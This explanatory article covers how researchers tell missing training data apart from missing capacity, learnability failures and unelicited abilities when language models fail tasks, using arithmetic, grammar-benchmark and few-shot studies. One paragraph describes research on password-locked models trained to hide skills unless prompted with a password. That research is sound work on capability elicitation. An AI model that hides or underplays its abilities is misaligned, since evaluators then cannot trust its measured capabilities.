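# Telling missing training data from missing capacity when AI models fail tasks

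## Four reasons a model can fail a task

Failure diagnosis in artificial intelligence means working out why a model gets a task wrong, and in particular whether it lacked the right training data or would fail whatever data it was given. The question arises mostly for language models, which learn to predict text and answer questions by continuing it. Developers need the answer to choose between collecting more data and building a different model. Forecasters and people who test models for dangerous abilities need it too, because a model that fails only for lack of data may succeed once someone supplies that data.

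A language model is a large mathematical function whose behaviour depends on adjustable numbers called parameters or weights. During pretraining, an algorithm adjusts the weights until the model predicts a huge body of text well, one token (a word, a piece of a word, a digit) at a time. Fine-tuning is further training of the pretrained model on a chosen, usually small, dataset. After training, the weights are fixed, and a user can change only the prompt, which is the text given to the model. Few-shot prompting means including a few solved examples in the prompt. A chain of thought is the series of intermediate steps that a model writes before its answer. The model does a fixed amount of calculation for each token it writes, so writing these steps also gives it more computation.

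### One wrong product, four explanations

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) noted in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?* that models as large as GPT-4 and Llama 3.2 90B still failed to multiply two four-digit numbers. To study the failure on a small scale, they trained a tiny two-layer transformer (transformers are the design behind most language models) from scratch on 80,800 multiplication problems, each followed directly by its answer. After training, it got about 81% of the individual digits right, but only about 1% of the complete products.

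We could conclude very little from a single wrong product. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists three ordinary causes of such a failure: unstable generation, ambiguous wording, and a script that misreads the answer. It calls the failure "an observation rather than a diagnosis". Failing 99% of a thousand held-out problems is more informative, but even that result has four quite different possible explanations.

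The model may have had too little exposure, meaning its training included too little material relevant to the task. The 80,800 problems cover only about a thousandth of the possible pairs of four-digit numbers. Or the model may lack capacity, which is what a model of a given architecture and size could do with the best possible training data. This model has only two layers. The failure may also be one of learnability, where some setting of the weights solves the task but training does not find it even with ample data. Lastly, the model may have a latent capability, an ability it does not show when asked in the ordinary way. Getting a model to show such an ability, by prompting, tools or light training, is called elicitation.

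Bai and colleagues could decide between these explanations for their small model. They trained the same architecture on the same problems, this time with the working written out between question and answer, and deleted eight tokens of the working after each pass through the data until only question and answer remained. This model got 100%. The two-layer architecture therefore has the capacity, because they had found a set of weights that solves the task. Under standard training, the small model did no better after 60 passes than after 13, and a larger model with 12 layers also stayed at 1% accuracy. Both models learned the outer digits quickly but never learned most of the middle ones. A middle digit depends on many pairs of input digits at once, and training had settled into a solution that ignored some of them. The failure was one of learnability, since accuracy rose to 99% when the researchers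 added a training signal that made the model predict the running sum.

The successful model may simply have had better data, since worked steps and running sums are both extra material about multiplication. A later experiment avoids most of this problem. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau (2026) trained a model of 4.8 million parameters on a million four-digit products without intermediate steps. The model got 1% right in the only run without spaces between digits, and 89%, 80% and 78% in three runs with them. A space carries no information about arithmetic, but it does add positions at which the model can compute. Satariyan and colleagues have not yet separated that effect from their preferred explanation, that the space gives each digit a position with no other use.

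The latent-capability explanation fits large commercial models well, though not a toy model that has seen only one format. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) had Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 answer arithmetic problems of five to seven operations immediately, with no working. It got 46% right, and 60% when the prompt contained ten copies of the problem. The weights were the same in both conditions, so at least some of the failures in the first condition happened because the prompt did not draw out an ability the model already had.

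### Three kinds of error, and a cause outside them

Learning theory has an older way to sort failures, and three of the four causes fit it fairly well. Bottou and Bousquet (2008), in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, compare predictors by their expected loss on new cases, where loss is a number for how wrong an answer is. Write R for that expected loss, and consider four predictors:

- A is the best predictor there could be.
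- B is the best one in the family under consideration. For a language model, the family is one architecture at one size, with every possible setting of its weights.
- C is the member of the family with the lowest loss on the training examples at hand.
- D is the predictor that training actually returns.

The shortfall of D against A then splits into a sum, in which each term is an average over random draws of the training set:

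R(D) − R(A) = [R(B) − R(A)] + [R(C) − R(B)] + [R(D) − R(C)]

R(B) − R(A) is the approximation error, the loss that remains because the family contains no better model. R(C) − R(B) is the estimation error, which comes from fitting the model to a finite sample. R(D) − R(C) is the optimization error, which arises because the training algorithm stops short of the best fit. A larger family lowers the approximation error but tends to raise the estimation error. More examples lower the estimation error. A looser stopping rule raises the optimization error but saves time. This can be worthwhile when computing time is limited, because the algorithm gets through more examples.

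Approximation error corresponds to missing capacity, estimation error to too little exposure, and optimization error to a learnability failure. In the multiplication example, the weights that reached 100% belong to the same family, so the approximation error is close to zero. Those weights also fit the training problems, so C, the best fit to those problems, must fit them at least as well. But the model that standard training returned got only about 1% of its own training problems right, far fewer than C would. That gap points to optimization error, and two training runs are enough to find it.

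The correspondence is loose in places. Bottou and Bousquet assume that training examples and test cases come from the same distribution, which is rarely true of a language model's test questions. If a corpus contains nothing on some subject, drawing more text from the same source will not help, so the trouble is not really estimation error in their sense, though "exposure" still has to cover it. Bottou and Bousquet's optimization error is also milder than what Bai and colleagues found. In Bottou and Bousquet's detailed analysis, the training loss has a single minimum and more computing time always brings the algorithm closer to it, whereas the multiplication model had stopped improving altogether.

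The sum does not include elicitation. All three terms compare one predictor with another on inputs that the theory takes as given. With a language model, the person asking chooses the input, and can ask the same question on its own, after ten solved examples, or ten times. These choices change the score even though the weights, and therefore A, B, C and D, stay the same. The framework could cover this effect by treating an awkward prompt as a shift in the test distribution, but that would hide the practical point that the remedy is a better prompt and requires no training.

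Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, observed a model in this state during training. They trained small image generators on pictures of large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, then asked for small blue circles, which the training set had left out. At a certain point in training, the researchers could get the right picture by directly altering the model's internal representations, but the ordinary request worked only later. Their experiment shows that a model can acquire an ability before a normal prompt elicits it. These were toy models with tiny images, and Park and colleagues only hypothesize that the same holds for large models.

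### Architectural limits and too few parameters

Missing capacity comes in two forms, which need different remedies. With an architectural limit, no setting of the weights solves the task within the allowed computation. With a shortage of parameters, a larger model of the same design could solve it. The smallest model that Bai and colleagues trained successfully with their gradual method had two layers and four attention heads (the components that fetch information from earlier tokens). Smaller models may have lacked the capacity, or they may have had it and failed to learn.

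A model can fail a task for reasons unrelated to its parameter count. *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) describes a neural cellular automaton, a grid of cells that update themselves from their neighbours by one shared rule, with only 321 parameters. It learned the local steps of schoolbook long multiplication and stayed at 100% accuracy on numbers 683 times longer than those in its training data. Standard transformers score near zero on numbers longer than those they trained on, and adding parameters does not help, so a lack of parameters is not the cause. This does not prove an architectural limit, since training might again be missing a solution that exists. Such a solution exists for four-digit numbers. For numbers of any length, the relevant evidence is theorems from circuit complexity about what a fixed number of layers can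 compute.

Sometimes a model's written working shows which step needs more computation than the model can do. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) reports that a very small model scored 0% on multi-digit multiplication although its written working was mostly sound. For 983 × 43, it split the numbers correctly and got all six partial products right, but gave their sum as 43,992 instead of 42,269. The format required it to add as many as nine multi-digit terms in one step, without subtotals. This pattern would appear if the model could not do enough computation per step, but also if the sum was merely hard to learn. To find out which, someone would have to train the model with subtotals and also try other ways of training it without them.

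A more systematic version of the same idea is to give the model everything a step depends on and check whether the step still fails. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), which studies models that handle images as well as text, calls the success rate on a task without help "natural capability" and the rate when the prompt supplies correct answers to the prerequisite tasks "intrinsic capability". If a model reached the right total only when given the correct partial products, its error would lie in computing them. Supplying them would not have helped in the example above, because the model already had them right. The comparison narrows down which step fails but does not show why.

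### "Cannot" needs a budget

Whether a model can multiply depends on what it may use, and a calculator makes the task easy. Satariyan and colleagues' model reached at most 89% when it answered directly, but 100% when they trained it to write out its steps. Greenblatt found that Opus 4.5 solved 45% of a set of easy competition problems when it had to answer immediately and 90.6% with 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

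The effect is larger on long tasks. The *Frontier AI Trends Report* from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes a simulated hacking exercise that would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. No model the institute tested could complete it until testers allowed at least 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped the runs at 10 million would have wrongly concluded that the models lacked the capability. A fixed token limit runs out first on the longest tasks, so a capped test understates ability where the tasks are hardest.

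Repeated attempts count as computation too. *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) sorts tasks by the probability that a model answers correctly within a limit on computation. A task is out of reach if that probability is below an extremely small threshold, and the model solves it reliably if the probability is above a much higher one. Between the two, success depends on luck. A model that succeeds on average once in a thousand tries will almost certainly fail for a user who asks once, but someone who can run it a thousand times and recognise a right answer has about a 63% chance of getting one.

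A claim about capacity, rather than about one trained model, should also specify the amount of training data. The 1% result for standard training comes from small models trained on 80,800 problems. Bai and colleagues cite earlier work in which a model with 2 billion parameters levelled off at 95% after fine-tuning on multiplication, which is still less accurate than a pocket calculator. The small models' results are therefore not enough to conclude that, without special training, more data and larger models make no difference.

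*A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) recommends that a claim about a trained system identify the system by name, version and, where possible, architecture and parameters, and state whether it is a fine-tuned variant. The claim should also give the form of access, settings, tools, and token or query limit used in the test. "The model cannot do this" is shorthand for a claim that includes these details.

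### What it is to have a capability

Capacity is a property of an architecture at a given size, while a capability is a property of a particular trained model and its weights. The two-layer architecture had the capacity for multiplication, but standard training produced a model without the capability. Most disputes about what a model "can" do are about capability, which researchers have tried to define.

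In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to hide skills unless the prompt contained a password, so they needed to define what it means for a model to have a capability. They say a model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a representative set of inputs, and possesses the capability if it does this under some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that does not itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could tell the model to act as a professional translator but could not include a French–English dictionary.

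Under this definition, one working prompt is enough to prove that a skill is present, but absence is very hard to prove because, as Greenblatt and colleagues point out, the next prompt might work even after a thousand have failed. The definition also depends heavily on what counts as "reasonable". Ten solved examples might remind a model of a skill or might teach it a simple rule on the spot, and the definition gives no sharp test for telling these apart. It also deliberately leaves out whatever a user could bring out with a little fine-tuning.

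Harding and Sharadin (2024) propose a more demanding account, drawn from philosophy, in *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* They say a model can do something if there are conditions under which it would reliably succeed when it "tried". A model "tries" to add, in their sense, when adding is the best explanation of its output. They suggest testing this by checking that the output changes when the numbers change and stays the same when the question is rephrased. If a prompt reads "Whatever I ask, output 57" and then asks for 23 + 34, the model prints the correct answer, but it would also print 57 for 24 + 34, so it was not adding. An evaluator following their protocol varies the prompts and settings, discards the outputs that were not attempts, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds in the rest.

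This definition handles memorised answers and refusals better than the simpler one. Memorised answers don't count as evidence of skill, because they fail when the question changes, and a model that refuses a task hasn't attempted it, so the refusal doesn't show inability. The definition also separates the effects of different prompting methods. Harding and Sharadin suggest that solved examples make a model more likely to attempt the intended task, while a chain of thought makes an attempt more likely to succeed.

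Proving that a model lacks an ability is still hard. Harding and Sharadin's protocol concludes that an ability is absent if no set of conditions brings reliable success, but an evaluator can only try some of them. If most outputs are not attempts at the task, few are left to judge by. Behaviour alone may also leave it unclear what "best explains" an output, and Harding and Sharadin accept that researchers may have to look inside the model to find out. They also raise the case of a model trained so that it never, under any prompt, attempts to write hate speech. It might still be true that the model would succeed if it tried, yet one would want to say that it had lost the ability. Philosophers call this the Lehrer–Chisholm objection to "would if it tried" accounts of human ability, and Kittle (2023), in *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals*, thinks it is powerful. Harding and Sharadin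 could answer this objection by tying ability to actions that the model has a real chance of taking, but that complicates the account and makes absence depend on judging how small a chance is too small.

Many researchers use a coarser division. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) defines a capability as performance that stays well above a baseline even when the wording changes slightly. It divides capabilities into latent ones, which prompting or steering can bring out, and absent ones, which need training. This division is workable, but "absent" covers models that lacked the data, models that are too small, and models whose training got stuck.

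### What each cause predicts

Tests can distinguish these causes because the same change affects them differently. The table gives the expected result for failures with a single cause, with the question format and the allowed computation held fixed. Real failures often have more than one cause.

Too little exposure and a latent capability both predict gains from examples and from fine-tuning. They differ in how much material is needed for a given gain, and in whether the gain extends to questions the material did not cover. A learnability failure and an architectural limit are harder to separate, since all four tests can show no gain for both. One approach, used by Bai and colleagues, is to train the same architecture by another route and test it under the original conditions. Success rules out an architectural limit at that problem size, but another failure is consistent with both explanations.

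| Cause | More examples in the prompt | A small fine-tuning run | A larger model, same training data | More targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Too little exposure | Gain if the examples contain the missing rule or facts, otherwise little | Modest gain, mostly on what the run covered | Little gain | Large gain that continues as data grows |
| Too few parameters | Little gain | Small gain, perhaps at the cost of other abilities | Clear gain | Gain that levels off below the target |
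| Architectural limit | No lasting gain | Gain on easy or short cases only | No gain on the hard cases from extra width; extra layers may move the limit | Gain on easy or short cases only |
| Learnability failure | Little gain | Stalls if the format stays the same | Little gain (12 layers did no better than two) | Little gain from more of the same; large gain from worked steps or a better format |
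| Latent capability, not elicited | Often a large gain from a few examples | Large gain from very little data, reaching questions the run did not cover | Uncertain; the gap between good and bad prompts may remain | Quick early gain, then flat |

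## Counting training examples and adding more

The most direct way to find out whether a model saw too few examples of a task is to look for them in its training data, then change the data and retrain. Outsiders can rarely do either with the strongest commercial models, because the companies keep the training text private. Most of the evidence therefore comes from large public text collections, such as the Pile, C4 and FineWeb, and from models trained on them.

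### Searching the training text

A corpus of a trillion tokens is too big to scan for every question. *Infini-gram* (2024) presents a search engine that counts word sequences of any length at that scale. It uses a suffix array, a list of all positions in the corpus sorted by the text that follows them. All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list, so the engine can find and count them in a few dozen steps. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to find the longest stretches of a model's answer that occur word for word in the training text and show the documents that contain them.

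A match proves that the corpus contained the passage, but the lack of a match is much weaker evidence that the passage was absent. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) reports a test on program code with renamed variables, where every new name breaks the exact match. For snippets longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace scored 30 to 45 points below a competing method on a measure of how high the true source ranks in the results. Models can also reproduce text they never saw in that form. In *Train Once, Answer All*, Bordt and Pawelczyk (2025) repeated an earlier experiment with a 1.5-billion-parameter model, which completed 74.4% of the test passages verbatim although none appeared verbatim in its training data.

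Frequency studies also relate the counts to accuracy. For *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning*, Razeghi, Logan and colleagues (2022) counted how often numbers appear in the Pile and tested GPT-J-6B, which was trained on the Pile, on arithmetic. The model was more than 20 points more accurate at multiplying by 24 than by 23. With two solved examples in the prompt, its multiplication accuracy was 77.6 points higher for the most frequent tenth of the numbers than for the least frequent tenth. For addition, the gap was 16.8 points. Even the "rare" numbers occur millions of times in the Pile, so Razeghi and colleagues doubted that the model had learned a general procedure. It did seem to have learned one for converting decades to years, which only requires adding a zero. With eight examples, it was almost always right on this task, and the frequency gap nearly vanished.

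Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, did the same for facts. For a question about Dante's birthplace, for example, they counted the documents that mention both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, an open model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of questions with about ten such documents and over 55% of those with ten thousand.

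Newer work has better indexes. *LMEnt* (2025) provides a corpus of 3.6 billion tokens with 400 million marked mentions of people, places and other entities, and sorts questions by how many passages contain both the subject and the answer. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* (2026) compares three models of 3.36 billion parameters, each trained on 60 billion tokens from a different corpus. All three corpora contained more than 99.9% of the vocabulary of ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, yet accuracy ranged from 60.8% to 73.7%. Whether a word occurs in the corpus is therefore almost useless as a measure of exposure. Accuracy was higher when words that are very common in the corpus made up more of the test's text. But the best corpus, FineWeb-Edu, consists of web pages selected for their educational value, so something other than its word frequencies may have raised accuracy.

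### Why a count can mislead

Common items are often easier too. For example, small and round numbers appear more often in text and are easier to multiply. Kandpal and colleagues considered the same objection for facts and checked human accuracy, which was highest on the questions with the fewest documents. However, those people had the relevant Wikipedia text in front of them, so the check shows that questions about obscure facts are not harder to understand, but not that the facts are equally easy to memorise. *LongTail-Swap* (2025) partly addresses this problem by asking the same kinds of question about words from different frequency bands.

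Retraining gives stronger evidence. Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on C4, then trained another after deleting every document they had counted as relevant to a sample of questions. The deleted documents made up about 30% of the corpus. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions with few, because the first model was already poor at them. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, which made it slightly worse in general.

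Their counts are only rough. They read a sample of 300 documents that had been counted as relevant and found that 33% contained enough to answer the question and another 27% contained something useful. They also discarded every question with a count of zero, assuming the software had failed to recognise a name. That is reasonable for plotting a trend, but the method then cannot separate facts the model never saw from facts it saw a few times, a distinction that diagnosis often requires.

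A further difficulty is that models learn skills from text that contains no example of them. The clearest evidence comes from grammar, largely because of *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a test set covering 67 grammatical patterns. Each pattern has 1,000 pairs of nearly identical sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model is right if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability, so guessing would score 50%. *Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) reports that when researchers removed the direct examples of a BLiMP construction from the training text, models' accuracy on it fell relatively little. In *Language Models Learn Rare Phenomena from Less Rare Phenomena*, Misra and Mahowald (2024) found that models could learn a rare construction, such as "a beautiful five days", with no instances of it in training, helped by related constructions.

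In *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026) identified sentences that help a model learn a grammatical phenomenon without being direct examples of it. They trained models of 67 million parameters on 2.4 million Wikipedia sentences and used influence functions, which estimate how a model's preferences would shift if one training sentence were given slightly more weight. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they set aside the direct examples, deleted the 60,000 most influential sentences that remained, and retrained. Accuracy always fell further than after deleting a matched random set, by a median of about 12 points. One influential sentence for a test of distant reflexive pronouns was "Several of ESPN's personalities also portray themselves."

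When Dai and colleagues ranked all sentences together, direct examples made up a median of only 5.7% of the top 60,000, so a search for the construction itself would have missed most of the text that mattered. Searching by shared vocabulary did not find the important sentences either, since deleting the closest matches did less damage. Indirect evidence also has limits, as Dai and colleagues note that *Can Language Models Induce Grammatical Knowledge from Indirect Evidence?* (2024) found only weak generalization from it. A low count is therefore a reason to suspect missing data, and adding data tests that suspicion.

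### Replacing one percent of the text

Renduchintala and Bhatia (2026), in *Heterogeneity in Formal Linguistic Competence of Language Models*, ran this test on nine BLiMP constructions. They first trained GPT-2 Small, a transformer with 124 million parameters, from scratch on 100 million tokens of FineWeb for 20 passes. The model scored worst on these nine constructions, below 50% on each. For each construction, they then trained a new model the same way, but replaced 1% of the web text with a million tokens of synthetic text aimed at that construction.

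A larger language model, GPT-OSS 120B, generated the synthetic text. The prompts specified a genre, some words to include and a grammatical template that at least one sentence had to follow. The resulting documents looked ordinary and had about 3,000 examples of the construction scattered through them. A control model's training data included 1% synthetic text that did not target any construction. Renduchintala and Bhatia also tried smaller amounts, 0.1% and 0.01%, the last of which contained about 30 examples.

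The table gives the percentage of pairs each model got right. The first pair only illustrates the pattern, while the others come from BLiMP. The last column, taken from the full results, gives the best score on that construction among the ten models that had no text written for it (the baseline, the control and the eight models given text for other constructions).

| Acceptable / unacceptable | Web text only | Control | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1% | Best without targeted text |
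|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the boys who Ann taught have ever won / The boys who only Ann taught have ever won | 20.9 | 17.0 | 41.9 | 31.0 | 69.4 | 45.4 |
| All convertibles weren't there existing / There weren't all convertibles existing | 23.4 | 12.6 | 13.2 | 25.2 | 51.8 | 23.4 |
| Martin did find out what / that every cashier that shouldn't drink wore | 23.8 | 24.6 | 26.4 | 28.6 | 41.2 | 33.3 |
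| Should Monica ever grin? / Monica should ever grin | 30.8 | 25.2 | 38.1 | 35.1 | 44.2 | 38.3 |
| It's herself who Karen criticized / It's herself who criticized Karen | 37.2 | 44.7 | 72.3 | 71.3 | 78.9 | 50.8 |
| Who have many women's touring Spain embarrassed? / Who have many women's touring embarrassed Spain? | 40.4 | 31.3 | 40.5 | 43.9 | 52.2 | 49.5 |
| David would cure what snake? / What would David cure snake? | 45.3 | 44.6 | 49.3 | 52.5 | 63.2 | 55.9 |
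| What lights could Spain sell and Andrea discover? / What could Spain sell lights and Andrea discover? | 46.5 | 40.7 | 52.7 | 59.3 | 62.4 | 56.2 |
| A lot of actresses that thought about Alice healed themselves / herself | 49.0 | 50.4 | 46.1 | 49.6 | 46.0 | 51.9 |

Renduchintala and Bhatia conclude that scarce data, rather than the architecture, was the main bottleneck for eight of the nine constructions. They infer this scarcity from the response to the added text. They did not count how often the constructions occur in FineWeb, because grammatical patterns are hard to search for.

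### How much the gains show

They report no repeat runs, which matters because two small models can differ a good deal by luck, and the last column gives some idea of how much. The score on the first construction rose from 20.9% to 45.4% in a model given extra text about sentences like the one with the convertibles. The score on a related BLiMP test, which also depends on *only* licensing *ever*, rose from 55.1% to 97.1% in the model given extra text about echo questions ("David would cure what snake?"). The unrelated text may have helped indirectly, or the baseline may have been an unlucky run.

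The effect is still real. On eight of the nine constructions, the model with the targeted text scored highest of all eleven models. If the text made no difference, that would happen only one time in eleven for any one construction. The size of the gain is less certain for some constructions than for others. For the reflexive in "It's herself who Karen criticized", the targeted model scored 78.9%, far above every other model's score. For the question about touring Spain, the targeted model scored 52.2% and an untargeted one scored 49.5%, so most of the targeted model's 11.8-point gain over the baseline could be noise.

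A model can also improve on a construction without learning it. Two of the eight constructions stayed below chance, at 41.2% and 44.2%, and two finished at 51.8% and 52.2%. With 1,000 pairs, the sampling error is about 1.6 points, so those last two scores are indistinguishable from guessing. A score far below 50% means the model consistently prefers the wrong sentence, so a rise from 23.4% to 51.8% may mean only that the added text cancelled that preference without teaching the right rule. The model clearly succeeded on only four constructions, with scores between 62% and 79%.

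The results by dose are similar. Four constructions improved at every step. The first construction, however, fell from 41.9% at the lowest dose to 31.0%, then rose to 69.4%. Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest a complicated interaction with the rest of the corpus, but models with no targeted text reached 45.4%, so the two lower scores may reflect run-to-run variation. The reflexive construction stands out because about 30 examples, each seen 20 times, were enough to raise its score from 37.2% to 72.3%.

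A gain this fast raises the question of what the model learned. It could come to prefer "It's herself who Karen criticized" simply because a noun follows "It's herself who" in the added sentences, without learning whom "herself" refers to. On two other tests of reflexives, the same model did no better than models trained without the targeted text. Warstadt and colleagues warn against treating success on one BLiMP pattern as proof of human-like knowledge, and recommend comparing several related patterns. *Evaluating Neural Language Models as Cognitive Models of Language Acquisition* (2023) adds that BLiMP's automatically generated sentences often vary little in structure and have implausible meanings, which makes a model more likely to succeed by relying on a narrow pattern.

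Comparing probabilities is an imperfect test of grammar because a sentence's probability also depends on its length, the frequency of its words and how plausible it is, as Li and Kim (2026) point out in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*. For example, *How to Make the Most of LLMs' Grammatical Knowledge for Acceptability Judgments* (Ide, Nishida and colleagues, 2024) calls the acceptable sentence in the convertibles pair nonsensical, and a model might reasonably assign both versions a low probability for reasons unrelated to grammar. Some of the original failures may therefore be due to the test rather than the model.

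### The construction that did not improve

The sentence about the actresses requires a model to match "themselves" with a distant noun and ignore the closer "Alice". The score fell from 49.0% to 46.0% with the targeted text, but this is no evidence of harm, since scores on this construction ranged from 44.9% to 51.9% across the eleven models. None of the three doses made a visible difference.

Renduchintala and Bhatia suggest that learning the construction may take many more examples or a model with a stronger built-in tendency to find the rule. A general limit of the transformer architecture is unlikely, because GPT-2 Large scored at least 73% on this construction when Warstadt and colleagues tested it. GPT-2 Large has 774 million parameters and was trained on an estimated 8 billion tokens. It had more parameters, layers and data than the small model, so we can't tell from its success which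 of these the small model lacked.

The added examples may also have been uninformative. The template asks for a noun, a clause containing a second noun, and then a reflexive, but it doesn't require the two nouns to differ in number or gender. "The actress who met Alice blamed herself" fits the template, but it is as consistent with the wrong rule (match the nearest noun) as with the right one. If many of the 3,000 sentences were like this, they gave the model little evidence about which rule was right. Too few parameters or a learnability failure would also produce no improvement. One could separate these explanations by first using sentences in which only the right rule works, then raising the share of added examples above 1%, and finally training a larger model on the same text.

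### A small model against Llama-3 70B

Llama-3 70B scores 49.6% on sentences like "It's herself who Karen criticized", while individual people score about 78%. Llama-3 70B has more than 500 times as many parameters as the model that got 78.9%, and its training corpus of over 15 trillion tokens was at least 150,000 times as large. More ordinary text did not help the small architecture either. GPT-2 Small got 36.2% after training on 10 billion tokens of FineWeb, and its accuracy on this construction rose early in training and then declined.

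Renduchintala and Bhatia take the comparison as a sign that the composition of the data may matter more than its quantity for learning grammar. That seems right for this construction, but the small model's training data included about 3,000 sentences built on the same pattern as the test, while Llama had whatever examples the web contained. The small model isn't better at English overall. Before any text was added, it averaged 74.8% across all of BLiMP, against 84.2% for Llama.

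The comparison does show that Llama's failure is poor evidence of missing capacity, because a far smaller transformer can pass the same test. This bears on a suggestion by Ide and colleagues that transformers may generally struggle with word order. Across the models and methods they tried, accuracy averaged 71.6% on BLiMP patterns where the two sentences contain the same words in a different order, and 87.9% on the rest. Seven of the nine constructions in the table are of the reordered kind, and all seven improved with more examples, two of them by more than 40 points.

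The comparison doesn't show whether Llama lacks the data or has learned more than it displays. Ide and colleagues raised Llama-3 70B's average BLiMP score from 79.6% to 84.4%, without retraining it, by preceding each sentence with a statement that the sentence was grammatically acceptable. Part of the model's shortfall therefore came from how it was tested. It is unknown whether that is true for this construction, or whether a few thousand extra sentences would have the same effect among trillions of tokens as they had among a hundred million.

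Such experiments take a lot of compute at scale. Dai and colleagues had to train 270 small models to validate their method. Bordt and Pawelczyk reduced the compute needed by running ten experiments within one training run of 210 billion tokens. The experiments altered 1.8% of the data in total, and they found that the experiments hardly interfered with one another. In one, an algorithm measured every 1,000 steps how well the model had learned some invented facts and adjusted how often they appeared. By the end, the model answered 25% of the questions about them correctly. In another, school-level reasoning problems replaced 0.09% of the training text. The 1.5-billion-parameter model became much better at such problems, and slightly but measurably better at problems that needed more steps than any in its training data.

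## Few-shot and open-book probes

Testing a model with a changed prompt takes less compute than retraining it and leaves its weights unchanged. Few-shot probes add solved examples to the prompt, while open-book probes add reference material, such as a manual, dictionary or grammar.

### Running the probe

The tester first fixes the model version, the settings and the number of tokens the model may write, then sets aside test questions and a separate pool of solved examples. The model answers the test questions with no examples in the prompt, then with two, five, ten, twenty and so on. For each number, the tester repeats the run with several random draws from the pool, because one unlucky set can distort the score. The tester then plots average accuracy against the number of examples. The examples have to match the claim under test. If the question is whether a model can multiply without written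 working, examples with worked steps would invalidate the test by leading the model to write steps too.

If accuracy on fresh questions becomes high, the model can do the task with its existing weights when given that context. That rules out an architectural limit and a shortage of parameters, at least for problems of that size and within that token budget.

Andrew Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) overturned a finding that transformers could not handle some nested sentences. Yair Lakretz and colleagues had tested them on sentences like "The keys that the man near the cabinets holds are old", where one clause sits inside another and each verb must agree with its own noun. The models were nearly perfect when the inner noun and verb were adjacent ("the man holds"), but adding "near the cabinets" between them lowered accuracy to below chance,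 and people did better. Lampinen pointed out that the people had received instructions and practice, while the models had received neither. When he gave large models a short prompt containing much less than the human training, they outperformed the people, even when the models' sentences were more deeply nested than any in the human experiment. His reanalysis of the human data suggests that people, too, may not have beaten chance on the hardest sentences at first.

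A flat curve is much harder to interpret, because the examples may be too few or the format unclear. In *Is In-Context Learning Learning?*, de Wynter (2025) tested GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and two open models on nine artificial tasks with up to 100 examples. One task was to decide whether a series of moves joins two pieces of a path through a maze. With two examples and no instructions, the models averaged 9%, although guessing would give 50%. The score was that low mostly because answers that were not in the required format counted as wrong. With 100 examples, still without instructions, the models averaged 77%. Across the tasks, average accuracy peaked at 50 to 100 examples, far more than most few-shot tests include.

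Correct examples can even hurt performance. According to *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026), if many of the examples share an irrelevant surface pattern, a model may treat the pattern as part of the rule and apply it to questions where it does not belong. A tester who sees no gain from one set of examples should therefore try quite different ones before drawing a conclusion.

### Recognizing a task or learning it

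Success on a few-shot probe is also ambiguous. If a model sorts film reviews into positive and negative much better after 16 examples, it may have learned the distinction from them. It may also have been able to tell the two apart already, and needed the examples only to identify the task as judging sentiment.

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct answers in few-shot examples with random ones. They used six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters and 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, normally with 16 examples in the prompt. Random answers lowered scores by only 0 to 5 points compared with correct ones, and the models usually still did better than with no examples. Other features of the examples mattered more. Replacing the example texts with unrelated sentences lowered scores by 3 to 16 points in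 three of the four set-ups. Replacing the answers with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the models predicted the answer directly. On these datasets, the examples mainly showed which task was meant and what an answer looked like.

A year later, Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, found that this was only part of the story. They distinguish task recognition, where a model uses examples to identify a task it already knows, from task learning, where it picks up a new rule from the way inputs and answers are paired. Write x₁, …, xₖ for the example inputs, y₁, …, yₖ for their answers, x for the new question and y for the model's answer. Under pure recognition,

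P(y | x, (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ)) = P(y | x, {x₁, …, xₖ}, {y₁, …, yₖ})

The right-hand side contains the inputs and the answers but not which belongs to which, so shuffling the answers would change nothing.

To measure each effect, Pan and colleagues tested models on three versions of 16 classification datasets. The first version had normal examples. The second had random answers, so only recognition could help. The third had no instructions and replaced the answers with arbitrary symbols such as 0 and 1, reassigned for every prompt, so a model had to work out from the pairs which symbol stood for which class.

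With random answers, even models of 350 million parameters beat guessing after eight examples, but neither larger models nor more examples improved the score much. With arbitrary symbols as answers, accuracy rose with both model size and the number of examples. The largest GPT-3 model and the 66-billion-parameter OPT needed only 16 examples to do as well with symbols as with ordinary answers. Large models can therefore learn a new rule from a prompt, but this rule was modest, because a model that already separates good reviews from bad ones only has to learn that good is now called "1". Pan and colleagues concede that this might count as an advanced form of recognition. The gains were also smaller on the harder task of judging how one sentence relates logically to another.

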